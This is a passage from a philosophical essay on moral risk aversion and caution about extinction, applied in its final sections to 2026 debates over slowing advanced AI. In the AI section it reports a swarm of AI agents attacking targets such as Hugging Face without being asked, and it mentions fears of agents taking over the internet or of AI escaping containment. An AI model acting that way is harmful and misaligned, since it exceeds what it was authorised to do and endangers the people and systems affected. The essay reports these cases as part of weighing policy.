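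Natural threats are different, since we can't avoid them by doing nothing. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that some speculative threat will destroy a later future worth a billion units. Removing the threat is worth 1,000 units to a risk-neutral agent, ten times as much as the best century in the launch case. She should still keep some money for other threats and for running a society that can respond to them. But that is also spending on precaution, so it doesn't explain why we may spend money on anything else.

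One of the two ways Munthe suggests to set a limit is to look for an option that is good enough. He imagines ten options for a new technology, from using it immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If a moderate amount of research is good enough, doing less is irresponsible and doing much more is hard to justify. The standard for "good enough" has to be absolute rather than a compromise between the available options, because a threat to all humanity would push the compromise towards spending everything. Munthe admits that nobody has yet worked out what that standard should be.

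The other suggestion, which Munthe finds slightly more promising, is to decide in advance when to stop. People are reluctant to start large projects without a clear plan, and once they start, they tend to find reasons to continue. A government might therefore fund two years of research into a speculative threat and agree beforehand what would justify more. Munthe accepts that the limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but thinks a reasonable limit is better than ignoring the threat or letting it dominate. This seems sensible, but it justifies stopping by human weaknesses rather than by anything about the threat, so a government without those weaknesses would have no such reason to stop. Even an ordinary government will have to say which findings would justify more research, and because the possible loss is so large, it will be tempted to count almost any finding as a reason to continue.

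## Moral reference points, harm and consent

Munthe wanted an absolute standard for when a society has done enough about a danger. Such a standard might also justify caution more directly. If some level of outcome is morally significant, falling short of it could matter more than exceeding it by the same amount. A gamble that risks a large shortfall would then be worse than its expected value suggests.

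### Steele's benchmark

Steele makes a proposal along these lines after rejecting ordinary risk aversion. She thinks caution can be a moral reason for choice when we have a benchmark (or reference point) to aspire to, and this benchmark "rightly transforms" how the expected gains and losses of different actions compare. "Rightly" means that morality has to supply the benchmark. Her abstract doesn't say where the benchmark lies, or whether it applies to each possible outcome or to whole options, so the formulas below are reconstructions and may differ from what she has in mind.

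The simplest version applies to outcomes. Let b be the benchmark, and let shortfalls below it count λ times as much as gains above it. An outcome worth x then scores x − b if x is at least b, and λ(x − b) if x is less. We multiply each score by its probability and add up the results. If λ is 2 and b is between 0 and 85, the launch case works out as follows:

Launch = 0.9(100 − b) − 0.1 × 2b = 90 − 1.1b

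Hold = 85 − b

Hold scores more when b is between 50 and about 88.9. There is an upper limit because Hold also falls short of the benchmark once b is above 85, and then scores 2(85 − b).

| Benchmark b | Launch | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 85 | Launch |
| 40 | 46 | 45 | Launch |
| 60 | 24 | 25 | Hold |
| 85 | −3.5 | 0 | Hold |
| 90 | −9 | −10 | Launch |
| 100 | −20 | −30 | Launch |

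The agent is risk-neutral again when the benchmark b is 0 or 100. At 0, no outcome falls short of the benchmark, so the extra weight never applies. At 100, no outcome exceeds it, so the extra weight applies equally to everything and only doubles Launch's lead from 5 to 10.

The level of the benchmark therefore matters more than the decision to have one. A larger λ widens the range in which Hold ranks higher, and if λ is 3, that range runs from 25 to about 91.7. But if b is above 94.4, Hold ranks lower however large λ is, because the certain shortfall from holding back is then larger than the expected shortfall from launching.

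Even at its most favourable level, the benchmark adds only a moderate amount of caution. With b at 85 and λ at 2, the society refuses the launch when the chance of extinction is above 8.1 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a risk-neutral society. To refuse at a risk of 1 per cent, it would need a λ of about 17.5. Adding a later future worth 1,400 lowers the risk-neutral threshold from 15 per cent to 1 per cent. Raising the benchmark by the same amount, with λ still at 2, lowers it further to 0.5 per cent, so most of the caution in this case comes from the size of the stakes.

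No evidence fixes λ at 2. In *Reference Point Theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) report mixed results from studies that asked people to rate how they would feel about winning or losing money. Some found that losses had more impact than equal gains, as psychologists often say, but some found no difference and others found that gains had more. A clearer result wouldn't settle the moral question, since people could feel losses too strongly or not strongly enough.

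We could also apply the benchmark to whole options. Comparing each option's expected value with b doesn't change the ranking, because 90 is better than 85 wherever the benchmark lies. Alternatively, we could treat one option as the benchmark and compare the other with it outcome by outcome. If Hold is the benchmark, Launch offers a 0.9 chance of gaining 15 and a 0.1 chance of losing 85. With losses counted twice, Launch scores 13.5 − 17 = −3.5, so Hold ranks higher. If Launch is the benchmark, Hold offers a 0.9 chance of losing 15 and a 0.1 chance of gaining 85. Hold then scores −27 + 8.5 = −18.5, so Launch ranks higher. Whichever option we use as the benchmark ranks higher, so this version supports caution only if we have a moral reason to use Hold.

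### Where the benchmark might lie

The status quo is the obvious candidate for a moral reference point, but it could mean either the world as it is today or the future we will have if we carry on as we are. If today's world is worth 40 and carrying on leads to 85, the first reading favours Launch and the second favours Hold. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, notes that different outcomes can count as the status quo by different criteria. He doesn't think this makes the status quo unimportant, but anyone who uses it as a benchmark has to explain which one they mean. It is also hard to see why we should aspire to today's world, with all its poverty and injustice.

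A benchmark that moves with the status quo does have one attractive result. Suppose an agent with λ = 2 always takes what she already has as her benchmark. She will always refuse a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the future and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything, because losses count twice as much as gains. If her benchmark instead stays where she began, she refuses at first, but accepts every such gamble once the future is worth more than about 24.5 times the benchmark. However, even with the moving benchmark, she would accept a gamble that triples the value of the future at the same odds.

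A decent continued existence for humanity is a better candidate for the moral reference point. It is something to aspire to, and extinction falls far below it. It also explains why caution about extinction needn't extend to every other choice. A charity choosing between a modest certain benefit and a better but riskier one isn't deciding whether humanity will have a decent future, so it can remain risk-neutral.

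A decent future may be worth much less than the best one, which weakens this benchmark. In the launch case, with λ at 2, the benchmark favours Hold only if a decent future is worth more than half as much as the best one. If it is worth only 20, λ must be above 3.5. The benchmark also gives less protection the better the future that the technology might bring. If success is worth 1,000 instead of 100, even a benchmark of 85 favours Hold only if λ is above about 97.

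We might instead set each person's benchmark by what she is entitled to, and give more weight to losses that take her below it. *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* defends a similar idea about economic development, the "Vulnerability Veto", which requires risk aversion about losses to the most vulnerable people. If everyone alive is entitled to the life she would have without the launch, then extinction would take eight billion people below their benchmarks. But people who are never born presumably don't fall short of anything they were entitled to, so this benchmark leaves out the loss of future generations.

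The last candidate, which the word "aspirational" might suggest, is an ideal future. This sets the benchmark at 100, which makes the society risk-neutral, so it launches. The society chooses Hold only if the benchmark is high enough to make extinction a serious shortfall and low enough for the safe option to reach or nearly reach it. Steele's proposal therefore needs a reason, independent of the available options, for setting the benchmark in that range. Otherwise we could justify almost any cautious choice by setting the benchmark at the level it guarantees.

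### Conserving humanity

Such an argument might come from the idea that we should keep what is already valuable. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He thinks we can value something as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it. Nebel illustrates this with the story of Job, whose family dies and who later has ten more children. The new children may be just as wonderful, but Job still has reason to wish that his first family had survived.

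Suppose, similarly, that humanity died out and another species, equally happy and clever, soon took its place. Someone who cared only about the total number of happy lives would regret little beyond the deaths themselves, but someone who shared Cohen's attitude would think that something valuable had been lost.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. According to *Why prevent human extinction?*, Frick thinks humanity is like natural wonders and great works in this respect. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, treats the conservative view as one of the main alternatives to counting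 future lives.

In the launch case, we can represent Frick's reason by adding some value C to every outcome in which humanity survives. Launch is then worth 0.9(100 + C) and Hold is worth 85 + C, so Hold is better if C is above 50. The calculation is the same as for the later future, but it doesn't depend on there being trillions of future people, or on its being good to create them. Many people who are unmoved by the number of future people could accept it. It also doesn't require a benchmark or extra weight for losses. In Steele's terms, it would be a correction to how we value extinction, and so only trivially a form of caution.

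We can't tell from the comparison with great works how large C is. We would go to some trouble to save the *Mona Lisa*, but we wouldn't give up half of everything else that was good to save it. Humanity is surely worth more than a painting, but that leaves a very wide range for C. Nebel says the reason to preserve valuable things isn't absolute, and that people who accept it may disagree about how strong it is.

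Conservatism can also count against a launch that succeeds. A powerful technology might transform or replace practices, languages and institutions that are valuable as they are. If losing them would lower the value of success by more than about 5.6 units, Launch is worth less than 85 and Hold is better. But this is a reason for caution about change, and it would apply even if the technology were certain to kill nobody.

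We may not need a special principle to explain these judgments. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that consequentialists can account for many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of final value. Humanity has a history that no replacement would share, so its extinction would remove that source of value too. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) proposes instead that we become attached to the valuable things in our lives, and that because severing an attachment is painful, we have a reason to favour things that someone is attached to. This may explain why we keep an old house, but it gives us little reason to prevent sudden extinction, which would leave nobody to feel the pain.

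*Question of Conservatism* (2008) is more sceptical. It accepts that we wouldn't want a world where we had even better relationships with completely different people, but takes this to show that love can distort our preferences in fortunate but not strictly rational ways. Job's case may seem stronger than this reply allows, since we don't usually think that a father who goes on mourning his first children has misjudged the value of his later ones. But each of Job's children was a person with a life to lose, and it is less clear that humanity as a whole has a similar claim on us beyond the claims of its members.

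### Is the benchmark only a bend in the value scale?

Suppose we set a fixed benchmark of 85 and count shortfalls below it twice. We could get the same choices by giving each unit up to 85 twice the value of each unit above it. On this scale, extinction is worth 0, the held-back future 170 and the best future 185. Launch is worth 0.9 × 185 = 166.5, so a risk-neutral agent chooses Hold. The benchmark then looks like diminishing value, with the value of each extra unit halving at 85.

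It has some of the same problems. With a benchmark of 55, Hold beats Launch by half a unit. If we add 10 units of good that exist whatever we do, perhaps in the distant past, and leave the benchmark at 55, Launch beats Hold by half a unit. A defender can avoid this by counting only the value that the decision affects, but she would then have to explain why the benchmark excludes everything else.

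The more serious question is whether the benchmark matters when there is no uncertainty. The society might, for example, be able to pay to raise its future from 80 to 85, or from 85 to 90, with no risk in either case. If it should be willing to pay twice as much for the first improvement, the benchmark affects how good outcomes are. Our original scores then left something out, and correcting them is caution only in the trivial sense. If it should pay the same for both, the extra weight applies only to gambles and looks like another form of risk aversion.

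Steele could accept the second description and say that she was objecting to risk aversion as people ordinarily understand it. An ordinary risk-averse agent gives more weight to worse outcomes wherever they lie on the scale, whereas this agent gives extra weight only to falling short of a benchmark that matters. A preference for avoiding such shortfalls seems easier to defend as a moral reason than a general preference for safety. But that defence depends on the benchmark mattering morally, and we have seen how hard it is to justify setting it at a particular level.

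### Status quo bias

People may also favour what they have for no good reason. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group could choose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of those with reliable service wanted to keep it, and 58 per cent of those with the cheaper, unreliable service wanted to keep that. Under 6 per cent of each group wanted what the other had. It is hard to believe that each group happened to have the service that suited it.

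Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to change something in one direction, she is asked whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad. If she thinks so, she should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If she can't, we have reason to suspect the bias. Their main example is human intelligence. Many people oppose raising it with safe genetic technology, and presumably nearly all of them would also oppose lowering it.

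Suppose that, in a similar variant of the launch case, the society has already launched the technology, won't know for a year whether it is safe, and can still shut it down and have a future worth 85. The probabilities and values are the same as before. An agent whose benchmark is the option she is already following would have refused to launch, because Launch scored −3.5 against Hold. But now she refuses to shut the technology down, because Hold scores −18.5 against Launch. She would not take on a 10 per cent risk of extinction, but she would not remove the same risk once she faced it. An agent with a fixed benchmark of 85 avoids this problem, since she would refuse to launch and would also shut the technology down.

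A second thought experiment tests whether the disadvantages of changing could explain the preference. A poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and scientists offset it with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they have ever been. Nobody would think we should add poison to the water to keep intelligence where it is. Bostrom and Ord conclude that it would also have been good to raise intelligence if the water had never been poisoned.

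They consider risk as a possible reason to keep the status quo, and reply that uncertainty favours it only if the possible bad results are worse in expectation than the possible good ones are good. They add that we may find it easier to picture what could go wrong than what could go right. An ape-like ancestor debating whether to become as clever as a modern human could hardly have foreseen poetry or medicine. They also argue that risk aversion would not settle the matter, since greater intelligence might protect us from pandemics and other threats. This reply is weaker in the launch case as we described it, because Hold has no dangers there, but real delays usually have some.

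Nebel answers that a preference for the status quo can sometimes pass the test. If both changes would damage something valuable that already exists, such as a culture's way of life, Cohen's principle gives us a reason to resist both. On this view, losing an existing valuable thing is worse than failing to gain an equally valuable one, which gives us a moral basis for counting some losses more than gains. But the fact that something exists isn't enough reason to keep it. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without any cost or confusion, and observes that many people would see no reason to refuse merely because Britain drives on the left now.

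His answer helps Steele's proposal only a little, because it justifies extra weight for losing what exists but not for missing a future we haven't reached. If today's world is worth 40, a benchmark at that level favours Hold only if λ is above 2.25. A conservative could claim that the loss of humanity matters that much more than a gain of equal size, but we can't tell from Nebel's argument whether it does.

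### When a new description moves the benchmark

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem shows how easily wording can change people's reference point. Most people preferred the sure rescue when the options were described as lives saved, but preferred to gamble when they were described as deaths. Bostrom and Ord explain that people start from a state in which nobody lives in the first version, and from one in which nobody dies in the second.

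Giving extra weight to losses doesn't by itself produce this reversal. The gamble offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 people, so both options would save 200 on average. Both options score 200 in the first version, where every outcome is at or above the reference point, and −400λ in the second, where every outcome is at or below it. An agent using our formula would therefore be indifferent in both versions. The people in the study must have been doing something else as well, such as giving less weight to each additional life saved or lost.

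But in the launch case, a new description can change the choice. One adviser says that extinction is the baseline and any future is a gain, which puts b at 0. Another says that the held-back future is already ours and the launch would gamble with it, which puts b at 85. The advisers agree on every value and probability, but the first recommends Launch and the second recommends Hold.

One possible reply relies on Steele's word "rightly". If morality fixes the benchmark, at least one adviser has the wrong one, just as someone might have the wrong value for extinction. This reply is fair, but it makes the earlier gap more serious, because someone who can't say why the benchmark is 85 and not 40 can't tell whether she has recognised a moral fact or only responded to the second adviser's description.

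### Risks that we impose on other people

The benchmark measures how good the world is, but we might also object to the launch on behalf of the people it would endanger. Suppose a factory makes a drug that would save three strangers, but making it has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a gas that would kill the man next door. The expected number of lives saved is far higher than the expected number lost. Still, the man could complain that nobody asked him, and that it was wrong to use his life this way. The launch would expose eight billion people to the same chance of death.

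This complaint doesn't depend on an unusual attitude to risk, since the man might love gambling and still object. It also differs from the view that we should defer to other people's risk attitudes, because it concerns who may expose whom to danger, whatever anyone's attitude is.

If we had a strict right never to be exposed to risk without our consent, almost nothing would be permissible, since even driving puts pedestrians at some risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, but accepts exposing someone to a risk if this is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, I may drive past your house because you may also drive or ride in an ambulance past mine, and we both benefit from having roads.

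Whether the launch meets this condition depends on who benefits and by how much. Suppose each person alive would live another 40 years if the society held back. A 10 per cent risk of immediate death then shortens each person's expected life by 4 years. If all the benefits go to the developers or to later generations, the people at risk get nothing in return, and Hansson's condition rules out the launch. But if success would give everyone more than about 4.4 extra years, each person would gain in expectation. The launch could then be part of a system that worked to everyone's advantage, provided the system also shared the benefits and dangers fairly. This ground for caution therefore doesn't forbid every launch that a cautious person would want to forbid.

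### What people could reasonably reject

Contractualism explains the complaint differently. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We compare individuals' objections instead of adding up benefits, so many small gains can't simply outweigh one person's death.

Contractualists disagree about what to compare when an action is risky. On an *ex ante* view, which Frick has defended in other work, we compare people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. If success would give everyone five extra years, the launch raises each person's expected lifespan from 40 years to 40.5, and it is hard to see how anyone could reject it on that basis. On an *ex post* view, we compare how people could actually end up. Someone killed by the launch would lose 40 years, but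 she would miss out on only five if we held back, so the objection to launching is much stronger than the objection to holding back.

The *ex post* view seems to support caution, but it may forbid too much, including air travel. Over enough flights, some aircraft will crash, and nobody gains as much from air travel as the victims lose. Weighting the victims' objection by the chance that anyone will be in a position to make it does little to permit air travel, because with millions of flights it is almost certain that somebody will be. The same weighting makes a large difference to the launch, where there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies.

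This version of contractualism would permit the launch but forbid a drug that gave everyone five extra years and carried a separate 10 per cent risk of death for each person. That is awkward, because only the launch could cause extinction. The drug would almost certainly kill about 800 million people, so the victims' objection keeps nearly all its weight. In the launch, the objection shrinks to a tenth of its weight, equivalent to 4 years, while the 90 per cent chance of five extra years is worth 4.5. If people are especially cautious about extinction, concern for individual victims doesn't seem to explain it.

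Actual consent would remove the objection, but nobody could get it from eight billion people, many of them infants. If 99 per cent agreed, 80 million would still have refused. Giving everyone a veto would let any one person block any risky project, including a vaccination programme that would save many more people than it harmed. *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* proposes a weaker requirement, that people affected by a risky decision should take part in it. A society could meet this requirement by holding a fair vote and still go ahead with the launch. The vote would be better than a secret order to launch, but it would not reduce the danger.

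Some people would also suffer if the society held back, such as patients whose disease the technology would have cured, and they didn't agree to the delay either. Defenders of the harm objection usually reply that killing someone is worse than failing to save her. This reintroduces the reference point, because killing a healthy person is a loss compared with the life she has, while failing to save a sick person is only a missed gain compared with the death she already faces. Some philosophers have argued that we distinguish between doing and allowing harm because we give losses more weight, and that the distinction therefore has no moral significance.

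Steele and Yeo (2025), in *Psychological Choice Theory and Moral Reasoning*, deny that this conclusion follows. They argue that a psychological theory could explain why we have an intuition without undermining it, and that whether it does undermine it depends on how the best explanation covers these intuitions together with our judgments in non-moral cases. That seems right. We would have some reason to distrust our views about killing if the same sensitivity to wording explained both those views and our views about credit card charges, but less reason if our moral judgments remained steady while the others changed.

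Even if the distinction is sound, it covers only dangers that people create. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that the longtermist case conflicts with a plausible scepticism about adding up different people's claims. The asteroid defence discussed earlier would reduce each person's risk by one in two million. A patient who will certainly die without treatment has a far stronger individual claim to the money. So someone who compares claims one by one may object strongly to the launch but have hardly any reason to pay for the asteroid defence, although both concern extinction.

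### People who will never exist

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to extinction in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end intelligent life and civilisation, cause people pain or early death, and cause them psychological harm. She argues that only the last two, which are harms to people who exist, can make it wrong, because somebody who is never born can't reject a principle and the loss of civilisation isn't in itself any individual's objection.

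On her view, most of Parfit's reasons for fearing extinction do not apply. A war that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99 per cent because it kills another 80 million people, not because it prevents future generations. It also seems that nobody would be wronged if everyone now alive freely decided not to have children and was content with the result. Many people will find that hard to accept. Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, often horribly and too early, and that the key difference seems to be that others will survive them. Those who agree will need to appeal to the value of future lives or the final value of humanity, as well as to a duty not to kill.

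The view that creating happy people makes the world neither better nor worse might support Finneron-Burns's conclusion, but Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, shows that this kind of neutrality surprisingly lets a new happy life cancel out a gain to someone else. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 3. We could raise the second person to 4 and also create a third person at 1. That looks like an improvement, since one person gains and the new life is still worth living. But leaving the first two at 3 and creating the third person at 3 would be better still, because welfare would be both higher in total and more equal. If creating people is neutral, that alternative is no better than the starting point, so the first change can't be better than the starting point either.

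Neutrality similarly implies that world peace followed by many future generations might not be better than extinction, even though it would be enormously better for everyone now alive. Steele suggests that this is neutrality's most disturbing consequence. A contractualist can avoid it, because she asks who could object to an act and doesn't need to rank worlds with different populations. But she then can't use neutrality's ranking to explain why future lives should be left out.

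The duty not to endanger people extends to some who aren't alive yet. If a technology launched today might kill everyone in a hundred years, its victims would be people with lives to lose, though most of them haven't been born. Those not yet born can't consent to the launch or vote on it. Some of them may also owe their existence to it, because it will change who meets whom and when they have children. This doesn't seem to cancel their complaint about being killed, but it makes it harder to say that the launch left them worse off than they would have been without it.

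## What the different grounds imply for advanced AI and long-term priorities

In 2026, companies, politicians and campaigners argued about whether to slow the development of advanced AI before it led to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This choice is much like the launch case. The best-known arguments for slowing down use several of the grounds for caution, but none of these arguments requires moral risk aversion.

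### The calls to slow down

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they didn't call for a stop or a pause, and they argued that no company or country could slow the pace alone. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

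This argument appeals to option value, and it could persuade someone who wouldn't slow down today. In the launch case, the chance to wait for a perfect test is worth up to 8.5 units, even to a risk-neutral society that would otherwise launch at once.

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, went further and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to, including the company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both reasons concern the probability and size of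 a disaster, so a risk-neutral reader who believes them has a reason to favor slowing down.

He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks another year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) could greatly reduce the risk. His argument therefore meets the main condition for option value, which is that we learn something by waiting. It also relies on the technology becoming safer in the meantime, which would be worthwhile even if nobody learned how dangerous it had been. He adds that society must have a say in how people use AI. This would require public deliberation, which is much less demanding than getting the consent of everyone at risk.

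OpenAI's leaders gave a different kind of reason on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to preserve "humanity's control over its own future". This is partly a claim about which futures are good. If a comfortable future run by machines is worth less because people don't control it, we should count that loss in its value before comparing any gambles. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as adding that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures grows, so he also relies on learning.

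AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and that a group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier AI development. The group's director thinks a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Option value can support such a pause, but not a permanent ban, which would rule out the technology whatever we later learned. Sanders justifies the ban by saying that many experts think "we cannot control" superintelligence. If they are right, the risk may be too high for any benefit to justify.

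The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AP that building superintelligence is comparable to playing Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk is about 17 per cent. In the launch case, even a risk-neutral society would not launch if the risk were above 15 per cent. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, though he may not mean extinction. At risks of this size, people can refuse to launch without an unusual attitude to risk if they think the benefits are no larger than those in the launch case.

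By early December, these calls had produced bills and company promises but no federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, of which only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pace. It would let a federal body limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Meanwhile, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and had promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. That wait has option value only if somebody tests the model during it and Anthropic can still change its plans.

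### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected the proposal to slow down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If holding back lets a rival win, the future in which we hold back is worth less than 85. This objection changes the description of the case, and people can make it without being fond of gambling. Anthropic has similarly argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

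In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He also objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. The launch case treats the risk as fixed, but if careful work reduced it from 10 to 1 per cent, Launch would be worth 99, and even an agent who squares probabilities would score it at 98 and launch.

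The argument then depends on whether careful work can achieve this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can, or why Anthropic would notice if it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If it would be, the only objection to a pause is that others would not join. Otherwise, the benefits of continuing must be large enough to justify the remaining risk even without any rivals.

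Suppose the developer in the launch case has a less careful rival. Launching now carries a 10 per cent risk, which the developer could remove by waiting for a perfect test. But the rival might launch during the wait, with a 30 per cent risk, and that launch would be worth 70. Waiting is better than launching now only if the chance that the rival launches first is below 8.5/28.5, or about 30 per cent. Adding a later future worth 1,400 raises this threshold only to about 33 per cent, because larger stakes increase both the value of testing and the loss if the rival launches first.

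It is hard to say how likely a rival is to get ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American advances. So if American companies held back their models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might stay about the same. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates depend on scarce evidence about how much Chinese companies gain by copying. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than the present lead, so his plan requires either that Chinese progress depend heavily on copying or that other countries agree to slow down too.

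When there is a rival, maximising expected value can also conflict with the duty not to endanger people. If the rival is very likely to win, a risk-neutral developer should launch now, since its own 10 per cent risk is better than the rival's 30 per cent. But the people it endangers could still complain that they never agreed, and the developer would have a strange defence if it replied that somebody else was about to do something worse to them. Those who accept the complaint may think that the developer should try to stop the rival in some other way, even if it is likely to fail.

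### Models of when to use AI

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a model from the economist Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) in which a utilitarian planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of additional consumption diminishes.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, and that 1 per cent more consumption initially makes life 0.2 per cent better. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as 10 per cent more consumption makes life more than 1 per cent better. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, this holds for about 50 years, and the planner accepts a total extinction risk of about 40 per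 cent. If each doubling adds only half as much value as the one before, it holds for about six years, and the total risk is about 6 per cent.

The planner is risk-neutral in both cases, and all the extra caution comes from the diminishing value of consumption. This kind of caution therefore avoids the main objections to saying that additional lives matter less, but it disappears if AI offers something other than consumption. According to Bostrom, the planner in Jones's model tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. That makes sense, because extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction takes away.

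Another reason for going slowly is that society can learn from limited use. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modelled how fast to adopt a technology that may do irreversible harm, if people learn about its dangers over time. For a simple example, suppose that a society could use AI in ten industries, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is unsafe. In each industry, it would add 1.5 units of value if it is safe and permanently destroy 8.5 units if it isn't. Adopting it everywhere at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 85 = 5. If the society starts with one industry and extends AI to the others only if nothing goes wrong, the expected value is 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 8.5 = 12.65, minus the value lost through the delay.

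This calculation works without diminishing value or a dislike of risk, but only if the harm stays in proportion to how widely AI is used. An AI system that could escape from one industry and kill everyone would be as dangerous in one industry as in ten, so gradual adoption would provide no protection.

In his own model, Bostrom weighs the danger of AI against the deaths that a delay would allow. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, not to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing and disease. He counts only people who are alive now and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If mortality fell permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence immediately, instead of never, would then increase their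 life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate until the launch and a risk from launching that falls as safety research advances. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a fifth every year, then on his mortality figures it is best to wait about seven years, until the risk is just under 10 per cent. If it falls by only 2 per cent of its level each year, it is best to launch at once, because more people would die during the delay than the extra safety would save. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, the best wait is less than two years.

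Assuming a constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years implies that one person in 40, or about 200 million people, dies each year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. With the actual death rate, the best delay in the example would be about twelve years, and the risk at launch would be about 3 per cent. The true best delay lies between this estimate and the one based on the constant rate, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older.

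Bostrom also lets the value of additional years diminish, using a coefficient of 0.26 from research in health economics. On this scale, someone would refuse a gamble with equal chances of doubling her remaining lifespan and dying now. He notes that we can also describe such a preference as a form of risk aversion, so we can't tell from his model which attitude produces the extra caution. The adjustment makes little difference to the choice between launching now and never launching. Without discounting, it lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to about 93 per cent. For comparison, if we treat the 40 years as certain, even someone whose moral risk aversion is given by r(p) = p^2.5, close to Buchak's limit for reasonable caution, would accept a risk of up to about 76 per cent.

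Who counts matters far more than risk aversion. Bostrom's 2003 calculation, which included future generations, justified a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. When he counts only present people, the best delay is usually a few years. Both calculations can be risk-neutral. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the paper leaves out other important factors that affect which timeline would be best. Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

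In another version of the model, the society doesn't know how dangerous its AI system is. The risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, all equally likely, and a system with risk r fails each safety test with probability r. The average risk is 50 per cent before any test. A single pass lowers it to about 20 per cent, and a second to about 12, even if nobody has made the system safer. The best policy is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This part of the caution comes from option value, and Bostrom emphasises that it depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

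### When the grounds disagree about a pause

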